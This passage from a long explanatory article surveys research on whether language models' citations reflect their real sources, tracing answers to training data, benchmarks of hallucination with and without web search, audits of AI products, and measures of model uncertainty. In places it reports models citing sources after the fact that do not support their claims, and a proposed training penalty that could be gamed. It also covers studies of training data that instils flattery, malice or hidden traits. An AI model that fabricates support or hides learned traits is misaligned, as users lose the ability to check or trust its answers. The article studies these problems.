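| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8 | 13.8 | 13.6 | 18.6 |
| RAGTruth (web pages) | 2.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 |

In one study, about one citation in seven was unfaithful on the Wikipedia questions, and closer to one in eleven on QAMPARI. Rewarding correct answers did not measurably help, and the only statistically clear change was that R-Search got worse on web pages. The lack of improvement makes sense because the agents earned the same reward whichever passage they cited. However, the study could have missed improvements smaller than about 7 percentage points. It also gave the agents five fixed passages, whereas they normally run their own searches. Their citations might be better in normal use.

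Calling these results "unfaithful" is an interpretation. Khan and Bhuyan admit that a model told to answer only from the passages could cite the altered document to follow that instruction, since the planted words do appear in it. They did not check by hand how often this explanation applies. The test also doesn't show where the answer came from. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the right article and then attached the wrong number. A citation that doesn't change could also be unfaithful, because a model that answered from memory could still pick the best-matching article. The one-in-seven figure therefore measures how easily a few words can move a citation, and the true rate of post-rationalisation could be higher or lower.

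Khan and Bhuyan suggest making the test part of training, with a penalty whenever a citation moves to the planted words. This would be cheap because it needs no human raters. But they always planted the words at the end of a passage, so a model could avoid the penalty by giving less weight to the ends of passages, unless the developer varied the position.

Examining the model's internal computations gives more direct evidence. In *How Do LLMs Cite?* (June 2026), van Dort and Heuss studied what determines whether Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds a citation. They gave it a question such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" with either a relevant document ("Kampala is the capital of Uganda") or an irrelevant one. They then used activation patching, which meant copying parts of the model's internal state from one run into the other, and measured how this changed the model's likelihood of starting a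 citation after its answer.

Whether the model gave a citation depended heavily on matching names. Early in the computation, the model marks "Uganda" in the question if the same name appears in the document. Changing the internal state at that word alone was enough to restore or break the citation, although the question was worded identically in both runs. The state at "Kampala", the answer, was not among the strongest influences. Van Dort and Heuss infer that the model may use a shortcut for citing that is partly separate from how it finds the answer.

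But they did not trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't show how far the two processes overlap. Their documents also made name matching a good strategy, because a document that named the right country contained the answer. A harder test would include a document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital. When they strengthened the same components on questions with several documents, the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. The components evidently affect those citations too, but strengthening them corrected very few.

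The evidence on faithful citation comes from one model with 104 billion parameters, released in 2024, and several with 7 or 8 billion. None of these studies tested a frontier model. Larger models may be better at matching meanings and rely less on matching names, but the way they cite doesn't guarantee this.

### Tracing an answer to the training data

When a model answers from memory, the cause lies in its training data. In principle, a researcher could find out how much one document mattered by training the model again without it, but this would cost as much as the original training. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. They ask how the probability of an answer would change if training had given one document slightly more weight:

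influence = ∇log P(answer)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × ∇log P(document)

The last factor, ∇log P(document), is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, that gives the direction in which training on the document pushes the parameters. The first factor is the same kind of list for the answer, and gives the direction that would make the answer more probable. The document makes the answer more probable if the two directions agree and less probable if they are opposed.

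H, the Hessian, describes how quickly the model gets worse at predicting the rest of its training data as the parameters move. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks the document's push in directions where those predictions would worsen quickly. For a model with two parameters, suppose the document's push is (1, 3) and the answer's direction is (2, 1). Without H⁻¹, the influence would be 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5. If moving the second parameter worsens the predictions ten times as quickly as moving the first, the push becomes (1, 0.3), and the influence falls to 2 × 1 + 1 × 0.3 = 2.3.

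For a model with 8 billion parameters, H would have 64 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, did this for models with up to 52 billion parameters. They found that influence was spread over many documents, so the answers they studied were not simply copied from a few. The most influential passages tended to share words with the answer in smaller models, but in the largest they more often shared its theme and could even be in another language.

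Word order strongly affected how much a passage influenced the model. A passage stating that the first president of the United States was George Washington influenced the model when it had to complete that sentence with his name. A passage that put the name before the description had almost no influence, although a reader would accept either passage as a source.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) examined this gap by tracing facts in a model with 8 billion parameters to a collection of 160 billion tokens. Keyword search was better at finding documents that stated a fact, while their influence method was better at finding documents that made the model more likely to give it as an answer. Many of the most influential documents did not state the fact. Some contained only part of it, and others strengthened a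 general expectation, such as which names are common in a country, that happened to favour the right answer. The gap narrowed as models got larger and trained on more data, so it may be smaller in current models.

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, finds passages in a model's reply that appear word for word in its training data. It does not test whether the training text caused the reply. It works with the institute's OLMo models, whose training data is public. Within seconds, it searches an index of several trillion training tokens, keeps the longest and most unusual matches, highlights them in the reply and shows the documents that contain them.

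A match can reveal a passage the model has memorized or the origin of an odd phrase. But the search misses documents that give the same fact in other words. If the model writes that the Moon's diameter is 3,475 kilometres, a page that describes the Moon as "3,475 km across" won't match. A match also doesn't prove influence, because the model might have written the same words without that document. The OLMoTrace paper warns against treating matches as causes or as supporting evidence.

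### Finding the data behind unwanted behaviour

Developers also want to trace bad habits, such as flattery or making things up, to the examples that taught them. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, did this without influence functions. They compared a model's internal state when it showed a trait with its state when it didn't, and used the average difference as a direction for the trait. They then measured how much further the responses in a training dataset pointed in that direction than the responses the model would have given on its own.

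This method predicted which datasets would make two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters more prone to hallucination, flattery or malice. It also flagged individual examples that a language model had missed when filtering the data. Some of the examples that encouraged hallucination were replies to vague requests, such as a request to continue a story that was not in the conversation. Such a reply teaches the model to invent what is missing instead of asking for it, even though nothing in the reply is obviously false.

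Training data can also pass on a trait that neither a search for matching text nor a human reader would find in it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls, had it generate sequences of numbers, and trained a copy of the original model on those numbers. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. Undesirable behaviour spread in the same way, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. The effect largely disappeared when the two models started from different bases.

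## How much do retrieval and citations reduce errors?

Retrieval and citations should help most when a model lacks a fact that some document contains, and for simple facts they do. With web search, GPT-5-thinking correctly answered 95.1% of SimpleQA, a set of short questions with one undisputed answer each. SimpleQA's makers estimate that about 3% of its reference answers are wrong, so there is little left to gain. In *HALLUHARD*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason for building a harder benchmark, with questions that need long answers and details that few web pages repeat.

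### The HalluHard experiment

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Half of the research-paper questions are based on papers with over 1,000 citations and half on papers with 5 to 30. The papers and guidelines date from 2023 or earlier, so the models could have seen them in training.

Each conversation has three turns. The model answers an opening question, then two follow-up questions from a second language model, which plays the user and reads the conversation before asking each one. Except in programming conversations, every question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with in-text citations.

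An automated judge extracts individual claims from the answers, each with its citation, and searches the web for the source. It can download whole web pages and PDFs, whereas an earlier judge called SAFE sees only the snippets in search results. It then picks out the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words, and a language model decides whether the source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination:

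hallucination rate = hallucinated claims / claims checked

The rules are strict. In law, a citation fails even if only its year is wrong, and a claim fails if the source supports only part of it.

The judge needs the full text to catch some citation errors. For example, a model wrote that SimpleQA covers "time-sensitive knowledge" and cited the SimpleQA paper. The paper exists, but it says that the answers should not change over time, so someone who only looked up the title would miss the error.

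To test the judge, two postgraduate students spent about ten hours checking more than 120 claims from ten answers about research. The judge agreed with them on 97.0% of the references and 87.9% of the content, while SAFE agreed with them on 81.8% of the content. The sample is small, so the gap between the two judges is only about seven claims. The students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content, so some of these decisions are hard for people too.

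Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge looks for code that refers to things that don't exist. For example, an answer might call `pandas.read_jsonl`, a function that doesn't exist in the Python library pandas. An answer with even one such error counts as a hallucination, so the programming rates are shares of answers, while the other rates are shares of claims.

To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues ran 100 of the 250 questions in law, research and medicine, and all 200 programming questions. They checked up to five claims per answer, or at most 1,500 claims per subject for each model.

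### What web search changed

Fan and colleagues ran two models both with and without web search. The table shows their hallucination rates in percent:

| Subject | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medicine | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
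| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average error rate and cut GPT-5.2-thinking's by a little under a third. Both models improved greatly on research and medicine. In programming, search halved GPT-5.2-thinking's error rate but did not lower Opus 4.5's, and in law only Opus 4.5 improved.

The rate rose in two cases, but by little enough that chance could explain it. For Opus 4.5 in programming, the increase was about 20 bad answers out of 600, or about 3 percentage points, and a difference would need to be around 5 points to be distinguishable from sampling error. The increase for GPT-5.2-thinking in law was even smaller. Search didn't help in these two cases, but there is no good evidence that it did harm.

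In law, GPT-5.2 gained more from reasoning than from search. Without search, its hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning and 25.7% at the highest reasoning setting. The 25.7% rate is about 10 points lower than its rate with search at the default setting. More reasoning didn't always help. GPT-5.2 hallucinated more at the medium setting (33.5%) than at the low one (28.8%), and the setting made almost no difference to Opus 4.5. Perhaps the models have already learned the rules that come up in bar exams well enough that search adds little.

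These rates count a correct statement about a treatment as a hallucination if the guideline it cites doesn't exist, so they don't measure the share of statements that are false. A model without search has to reproduce every detail of a citation from memory. Some of the improvement in medicine must therefore come from better citations for statements that were true anyway. Better citations still help readers check those statements, but the improvement doesn't mean that search made 56 of every 100 medical claims by Opus 4.5 true.

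The evidence on search also comes from only two models, both released in late 2025. The judge could not open the links that Gemini's search returned, and the open models Fan and colleagues tested had no built-in search. Without search, more capable models had lower average error rates (85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 71.8% for GPT-5 and 58.8% for GPT-5.2), so current models may well have lower rates than those in the table.

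Errors also became more common as conversations about law, research and medicine went on. Fan and colleagues suggest that models build on their own earlier mistakes, because their input for each answer includes the whole conversation. On research questions, GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect first-turn references later in the conversation, and Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256. Copying old references therefore seems to explain only a small part of the increase, although a mistake can influence later answers in other ways. In programming, the error rate fell in later turns, probably because users move from broad requests to narrow ones, such as fixing a single function.

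### Real sources that don't support the claim

Fan and colleagues found that, on research questions, Opus 4.5's reference failures fell from 38.6% to 7.0% of claims with search, and its content failures fell from 83.9% to 29.5%. GPT-5.2-thinking's reference failures also fell, from 28.1% to 6.4%, and its content failures fell from 73.8% to 51.6%.

The two figures overlap, because a claim whose source doesn't exist usually fails the content check as well. Subtracting the reference failures from the overall hallucination rate leaves the claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them:

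| Percentage of claims | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking, web search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source missing or misdescribed | 28.1 | 6.4 | 38.6 | 7.0 |
| Real source, claim not supported | 47.2 | 46.2 | 45.4 | 22.6 |
| Real source, claim supported | 24.7 | 47.4 | 16.0 | 70.4 |

Search removed most of the invented references for both models. But for almost half of its claims, GPT-5.2-thinking still cited a real source that didn't support them. It did cite many more real sources than it had without search, and among claims with a real source, the share not supported by that source fell from about 66% to 49%. For Opus 4.5, that share fell from 74% to 24%.

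The errors that remain are also harder to spot. A reader who checks only that each cited paper exists and matches its description would catch 37% of GPT-5.2-thinking's hallucinations about research when the model works without search, but only 12% when it uses search. There are fewer errors in total with search, but the reader has to open the papers and understand them to find most of those errors.

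Content failures persist partly because many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from their search results. For example, a search for a trial of Zelmarin, the invented medicine from earlier, might return only the title and the sentence "Zelmarin reduced pain in adults." The user wants details, so the model writes that pain fell by 30% over 12 weeks and cites the trial. The reference is real, but the model never opened the paper to get the numbers.

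The model's memory is also a poor substitute for the missing text. Fan and colleagues suggest that models learn papers' titles much better than their finer details, because titles appear widely online while the details appear only in the full text. They see a similar pattern in programming, where models invented functions or arguments more often than whole packages. Post-rationalisation would produce the same kind of error.

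The choice of sources also matters. Claude cited encyclopedic pages much more often than GPT, which cited research papers more often. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains why Opus 4.5 had fewer content failures. If so, part of its lead comes from citing pages that are easier to read, which may not be the sources a specialist would want.

Giving the models access to PDFs would probably help, but it wouldn't remove every content error. Tamber, Bao and colleagues report in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that models frequently add unsupported information or contradict the text even when the prompt contains relevant documents. They measured this at Vectara, a company that has tracked language models' hallucination rates since 2023.

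### Obscure and invented items

To test whether a model guesses or declines when it lacks the answer, Fan and colleagues wrote 350 short questions, separate from the 950. In art and research, half were about real but obscure items, such as paintings by little-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The other half were about paintings and papers that Fan and colleagues had made up. They worded both kinds the same way. For example, they asked for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real painting, and which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", an invented one.

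The models tended to decline to answer when the item was invented and to give wrong answers when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title has left no consistent trace in the training data, so the model can detect that it is unfamiliar. An obscure painting has left a few traces, so the model partly recognizes it, and a guess has some chance of being right.

To test whether a model admits ignorance, researchers often ask about things that don't exist, because any specific answer must be wrong. These results suggest that such tests make models look more cautious than they are. Users are more likely to ask about obscure things than invented ones, and search helps most with obscure questions, since the answer is usually on some web page.

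Reasoning made GPT-5.2 decline to answer more often, particularly on obscure items, but made DeepSeek's model decline less often. The models also declined much more on these short questions than in the long answers of the main experiment, so a model that declines to answer short questions may still invent details in a long answer.

### Documents, search, memory and images

The FACTS suite, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced in December 2025, covers more models and more kinds of task. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe its four tests. In the document test, a model has to write a long answer that is fully supported by a document in the prompt. In the search test, it can look things up on the web, and in the memory test it can't. The image test asks questions about a picture that often require outside knowledge, such as when a particular locomotive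 entered service. Scores for five of the 15 models, in percent of questions answered correctly, were:

| Model | Documents | Search | Memory | Images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 83.8 | 76.4 | 46.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.9 | 63.2 | 46.9 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 77.7 | 55.8 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 62.4 | 43.2 | 41.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1 | 73.2 | 30.6 | 39.2 |

The search and memory tests use different questions, so subtracting the memory score from the search score doesn't isolate the benefit of search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* makes this kind of comparison. For Opus 4.5, the search score is more than 42 points higher, but Cheng and colleagues chose the memory questions to be hard. They started with topics that many users ask about, took the least common of these, and used a group of open models to filter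 out questions that weren't challenging.

Filtering out easy questions can lower a model's score a lot without any change in the model. Suppose a model can answer 70 of 100 questions from memory. If the researchers remove 60 that it finds easy, it can answer only 10 of the remaining 40, and its score drops from 70% to 25%. A score of 73% on a separate set of search questions doesn't show how well it would do on those 40 with search. It might get nearly all of them right, because the answers to the memory questions are all in Wikipedia.

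Gemini 2.5 Pro's search and memory scores are almost the same, so subtracting one from the other would imply that search did not help the model. HalluHard avoids this problem by giving the same model the same opening questions with and without search.

FACTS is more useful for comparing models on the same test. On documents, Gemini 3 Pro scored 5 points below Gemini 2.5 Pro despite doing much better on search and memory, and GPT-5.1 scored almost 20 points below GPT-5. Both gaps are larger than the margins of error, which are about 2 points. Better knowledge and search evidently don't make a model better at keeping to a document, which retrieval-augmented generation requires.

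The image scores are low partly because the test is strict. To pass, an answer must include the essential facts and contradict nothing in the picture, in common knowledge or in a human-written list of facts. One answer described all the essential features of a mural but failed because it said the artist's signature was in white text when it was in black. GPT-5 contradicted the facts less often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, while Gemini included the essential facts more often. When Cheng and colleagues compared the automated judge with human annotators, only 63% of the contradictions it reported were real, so the true scores may be somewhat higher.

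Opus 4.5's score of 30.6% from memory counts only correct answers, so the other 69.4% may include questions it declined as well as questions it got wrong.

Google built the suite and its own model came first, which Hacks/Hackers notes as a reason for caution. Kaggle, a Google-owned platform for data science competitions, runs the evaluations and keeps some of the questions secret, which makes it harder for developers to train on them. In March 2026, The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026) listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first on both search (85.56%) and memory (78.93%), about 2 points above Gemini 3 Pro on each.

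### Audits of finished products

Benchmarks usually test a model through its programming interface. The products people use add their own search software, document collections and instructions, so researchers have also audited those products.

In an early study, *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang had people check the citations in answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, only 51.5% of sentences were fully supported by their citations, and 74.5% of citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that people found more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations, probably because answers that copy their sources closely are easy to support but read badly.

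Legal research tools search a publisher's own collection of cases and statutes instead of the open web, so they might do better. Some vendors had claimed that their tools avoided hallucinations or produced hallucination-free citations. Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested such claims in *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), the study that supplied most of HalluHard's legal questions. They wrote roughly 200 questions, registered their plan before running the tests, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it.

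The legal research tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. Lexis+ AI did best, answering 65% accurately and hallucinating on 17%. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research answered 42% accurately and hallucinated on 33%. GPT-4, which had no access to a legal database, hallucinated on 43%. This suggests that retrieval helped, but the products may also have differed from GPT-4 in their underlying models and instructions, so retrieval may not explain the whole gap.

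Ask Practical Law AI also hallucinated on only about 17% of the questions, but it gave incomplete answers or none to more than 60%. Of the questions it answered fully, it got more than two in five wrong. It also accepted false premises. When the researchers asked why Justice Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the case that legalized same-sex marriage across the United States, it gave a reason, even though she had voted with the majority.

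In medicine, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues built SourceCheckup, a program that splits an answer into statements and checks each one against the sources cited (*Nature Communications*, 2025). They tested seven models on 800 questions, producing about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources, and doctors checked some of the program's decisions. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. GPT-4o with web search was among the better models, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

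The largest audit of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in 14 languages, and graded about 3,000 answers. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem. 31% of answers had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, and 20% had major problems with accuracy. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. Broadcasters compete with these assistants for audiences and have a stake in how the assistants credit their work, which may have made the graders stricter about sourcing.

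The 45% can't be compared directly with HalluHard's 30%, because the 45% is a share of answers and the 30% is mostly a share of claims. An answer with more claims has more chances to include an error, as with long captions. The audit also didn't test the assistants without search, so it measures how often they fail but not how much worse they would be without their sources.

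## How is a model's uncertainty measured, and does it predict errors?

Models that search and cite sources still make many errors, so it would help users to know which answers are most likely to be wrong. Software can estimate this from a model's token probabilities, the confidence it states, the agreement among its repeated answers, or its internal activations. These estimates predict errors better than chance, but most of them miss mistakes a model makes consistently.

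### Calibration error and ranking

Researchers judge a measure of confidence mainly by two tests. The first, expected calibration error (ECE), shows how far confidence is from accuracy. A program sorts the answers into bins by confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, and averages the gap in each bin, weighted by the number of answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

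Suppose a model gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 48 right (80%), and gives 40 answers at 60% confidence and gets 22 right (55%). The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

The other test is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A perfect measure scores 1, and random confidences score 0.5 on average. For example, suppose two right answers have confidences of 90% and 60%, and two wrong ones have 70% and 30%. The right answer has the higher confidence in three of the four right-wrong pairs, so AUROC is 0.75.

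A measure can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Imagine two models that each get 70 of 100 questions right:

| Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.5 |
| 99% | 98% | 0.29 | 1 |

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) also mentions the case in the first row, the earlier example of a model that always states 70%. The numbers in the second row would badly mislead a user, but a developer could correct them. A developer who tested the model on questions with known answers would see that every answer at 98% was wrong and could relabel that score as 0%. Relabelling can't help the first model, because its right and wrong answers have the same score.

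ECE can also improve without the model getting better at judging its answers. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) notes that ECE may fall just because accuracy rises during training. For example, a model that always states 95% confidence has an ECE of 0.25 when it is right 70% of the time and 0.05 when right 90% of the time. *CALIBER* (2026) therefore reports ECE together with AUROC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one).

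### Token probabilities

The measure that takes the least compute is the probability of the answer itself, which is the product of its token probabilities. This penalizes long answers. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 5-token answer has a probability of 0.59 and a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.12. Researchers often use the average log-probability per token instead.

The same answer can also be worded in many ways, and averaging does not solve this problem. A model might put nearly all its probability on Paris as the capital of France but split it among "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris". Each version then has a fairly low probability, although the model is uncertain only about the wording.

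Multiple-choice questions avoid both problems because the model only has to pick a letter. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) found that the letter probabilities of Anthropic's largest models at the time, with up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated across a wide range of questions. Calibration improved with model size but got worse when they replaced one of the options with "none of the above".

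For open questions, the researchers had a model write an answer, then asked it whether that answer was true or false and used the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence. The models found this harder and tended to overestimate how likely their own answers were to be true. They rated an answer more accurately after seeing several of their other answers to the same question.

### Agreement among repeated answers

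A model that lacks a fact often gives a different answer each time. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, turned this into a measure that ignores differences in wording:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, usually ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. A second language model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other.
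3. Compute the entropy of the groups, where p is the share of answers in each group:

entropy = −Σ p × ln p

Suppose a user asks a model for the maximum daily dose of Zelmarin, the invented medicine from earlier, without providing its label or leaflet. Of ten answers, six mean 3 tablets, three mean 8 and one means 4. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90 nats (the unit of entropy when using natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning and 2.30 if each had a different one. This discrete version of the method performs about as well as the standard version, which weights each group by its token probabilities.

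The main weakness is that a model's answers can have an entropy of 0 and still be wrong. If the model's language prior favours 8 strongly enough, it might answer "8 tablets" all ten times, giving the same entropy as a model that had learned the correct dose. Asking a hundred times wouldn't help, because every answer comes from the same parameters.

Farquhar and colleagues try to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a wrong one. They do not claim to detect misconceptions learned from training data, systematic errors in reasoning, or falsehoods that training has rewarded.

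"Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy" tested six open models from 2023, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on five sets of questions. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, which means that if you picked one right and one wrong answer at random, it would rate the right one as more uncertain about 21% of the time. Entropy computed from the answers' exact wordings rather than their meanings scored 0.691, Kadavath and colleagues' true-or-false method 0.698, and a classifier trained on the models' internal states 0.687. The test included consistent errors, which semantic entropy is not designed to catch, so it may do better on confabulations alone.

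For longer texts, the researchers had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split the biographies into 150 factual claims. They turned each claim into questions, had GPT-4 answer each question three more times, and checked whether the new answers agreed with the claim. This detected false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

Grouping answers by meaning can also fail. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" in one answer and "1 October 1998" in others, the software treated these as different meanings and reported uncertainty, although the answers were compatible. The method also requires a lot of computation, because generating ten answers takes about ten times as much as generating one, and the software must then compare them. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) uses Bayesian statistics to estimate semantic entropy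 with much less computation.

### Probes on internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads the vectors inside a model as it processes text. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number in a vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) trained linear probes to estimate semantic entropy from these vectors. Once trained, the probes don't need repeated answers from the model. But a probe that estimates semantic entropy accurately will also give low scores to errors the model makes consistently.

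A developer can instead train a probe on the model's internal state, using answers labelled right or wrong. The probe could catch consistent errors if they leave a trace there. In Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, such a probe did worse than semantic entropy overall, and its performance dropped further on kinds of questions it had not trained on. Models that Kadavath and colleagues trained to predict whether they could answer a question had a similar problem. Their predictions carried over to some extent from trivia to mathematics and code, but were poorly calibrated there.

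Probes may work better on new topics and languages if they read signals other than the model's internal states. MBZUAI's *Truth from uncertainty* (2025) describes "uncertainty heads", which use attention weights and token logits. Artem Shelmanov, who led the research, says that a detector trained on internal states tends to memorize which topics it handles well. The uncertainty heads beat other trained detectors on every new topic except landmarks. Although trained only on English data, they did 13% better than other systems in German, 10% in Chinese and 9% in Russian. These figures come from Shelmanov's own university and only compare methods, so they don't show how many errors the heads miss.

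### Confidence in numbers and words

The simplest way for a user to measure a model's uncertainty is to ask the model how confident it is. This takes only one answer and no access to the model's internals, but the stated confidence tends to be high whether or not the answer is right. When Wang and colleagues gave mathematics questions to three small reasoning models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and most wrong answers came with high confidence.

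Models can also indicate uncertainty with words such as "probably". Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether these words track internal confidence in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets. A model could use "probably" for 95% or 40% confidence, regardless of how people use the word, as long as it did so consistently.

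Researchers estimated a model's internal confidence in a sentence by sampling more answers and calculating the share that did not contradict it. To give a word such as "probably" a value, they averaged this confidence over all the sentences in which the model used the word. If a model writes "probably" in three sentences with internal confidences of 90%, 80% and 70%, the word's value is 80%.

Within a dataset these values were fairly stable, predicting the internal confidence of new sentences with an average error of 8 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied values from one dataset to another, the error rose to between 12 and 29 points. For GPT-5 it rose from 11 to 26. A user who learned how confident GPT-5 was when it said "probably" in answers to one kind of question could therefore badly misjudge its confidence on another kind.

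The words also had similar values, so a model's choice between "possibly" and "likely" conveyed little. Most models seemed to rank the words in roughly the same order across datasets, largely because sentences with no expression of doubt usually had high internal confidence. Without those sentences, the correlation between rankings on different datasets fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Whether a model hedges is apparently more informative than which word it uses. Since Liu and Cohan measured internal confidence by agreement, their study can't show whether models hedge when they are consistently wrong.

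### Which measure works best on newer models?

Recent comparisons disagree about the best measure. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 methods on five models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and DeepSeek-V3 families, using trivia, school mathematics and programming. Deg and EigV, two measures of agreement that compare every pair of answers, did best overall. Deg measures how much the answers differ on average, and EigV estimates how many distinct meanings they contain, while allowing meanings to overlap. However, how well each method worked depended on the task and on whether the model reasoned before answering.

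Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, compared 16 methods of measuring uncertainty on GPT-4.1 and four open models. They discarded up to 75% of the answers, starting with the most uncertain, and scored each method by how much this improved the accuracy of the rest. A score of 0 means the method did no better than discarding answers at random, and 1 means it ranked the answers perfectly.

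They also varied the reason for the uncertainty by writing three versions of each of 539 questions. One version had a single right answer. Another accepted any of several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The last left out information needed to answer, so the only response they counted as correct was a request for clarification. The table shows average scores for five of the methods:

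| Method | One right answer | Several right answers | Single-answer and ambiguous questions mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| EigV | 0.580 | 0.420 | 0.427 |
| Semantic density | 0.644 | 0.392 | 0.427 |
| Stated confidence | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

On questions with one right answer, semantic entropy was barely better than the plain probability of the answer, which takes almost no computation. Semantic density, which uses both agreement among sampled answers and token probabilities, did best.

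Stated confidence came second, but its score varied greatly between models: 0.855 with GPT-4.1, 0.437 with Gemma-3-12B and 0.427 with Llama-3.1-8B. Asking a strong model to state its confidence as a number may therefore work well, at least on clear factual questions. However, GPT-4.1 was the only commercial model in the comparison, and it is more than a year old.

### Why ambiguous questions defeat many measures

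All 16 methods did worse when questions were ambiguous or had several right answers. With several right answers, the measures overestimate uncertainty. If a question has N equally good answers, a model that can produce them all might give each one a probability of 1/N, so each looks unlikely. A model asked ten times to name an animal that lives in the desert could give ten different correct answers. The semantic entropy would then be 2.30, the maximum for ten answers.

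Ambiguous questions cause the opposite error, an uncertainty score that is too low. If a model always assumes that "Georgia" means the country, it gives the same figure all ten times it is asked for Georgia's population. The entropy of its answers is 0, but a user who meant the American state gets the wrong number without a warning. Goloburda and colleagues found that models almost never asked which meaning the user intended. Uncertainty scores were also lower on ambiguous questions than on clear questions the models got wrong.

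A single score therefore can't show what a system should do next. The system should search or decline to answer if the model lacks the fact, give any answer if several are right, and ask the user if the question is unclear. *Understanding the Sources of Uncertainty for Large Language and Multimodal Models* proposes separating uncertainty by source (prompt wording, context and image processing) and using whichever part best predicts hallucinations. Reasoning models might notice ambiguity more often, but Goloburda and colleagues did not test any.

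### Does training after pretraining harm calibration?

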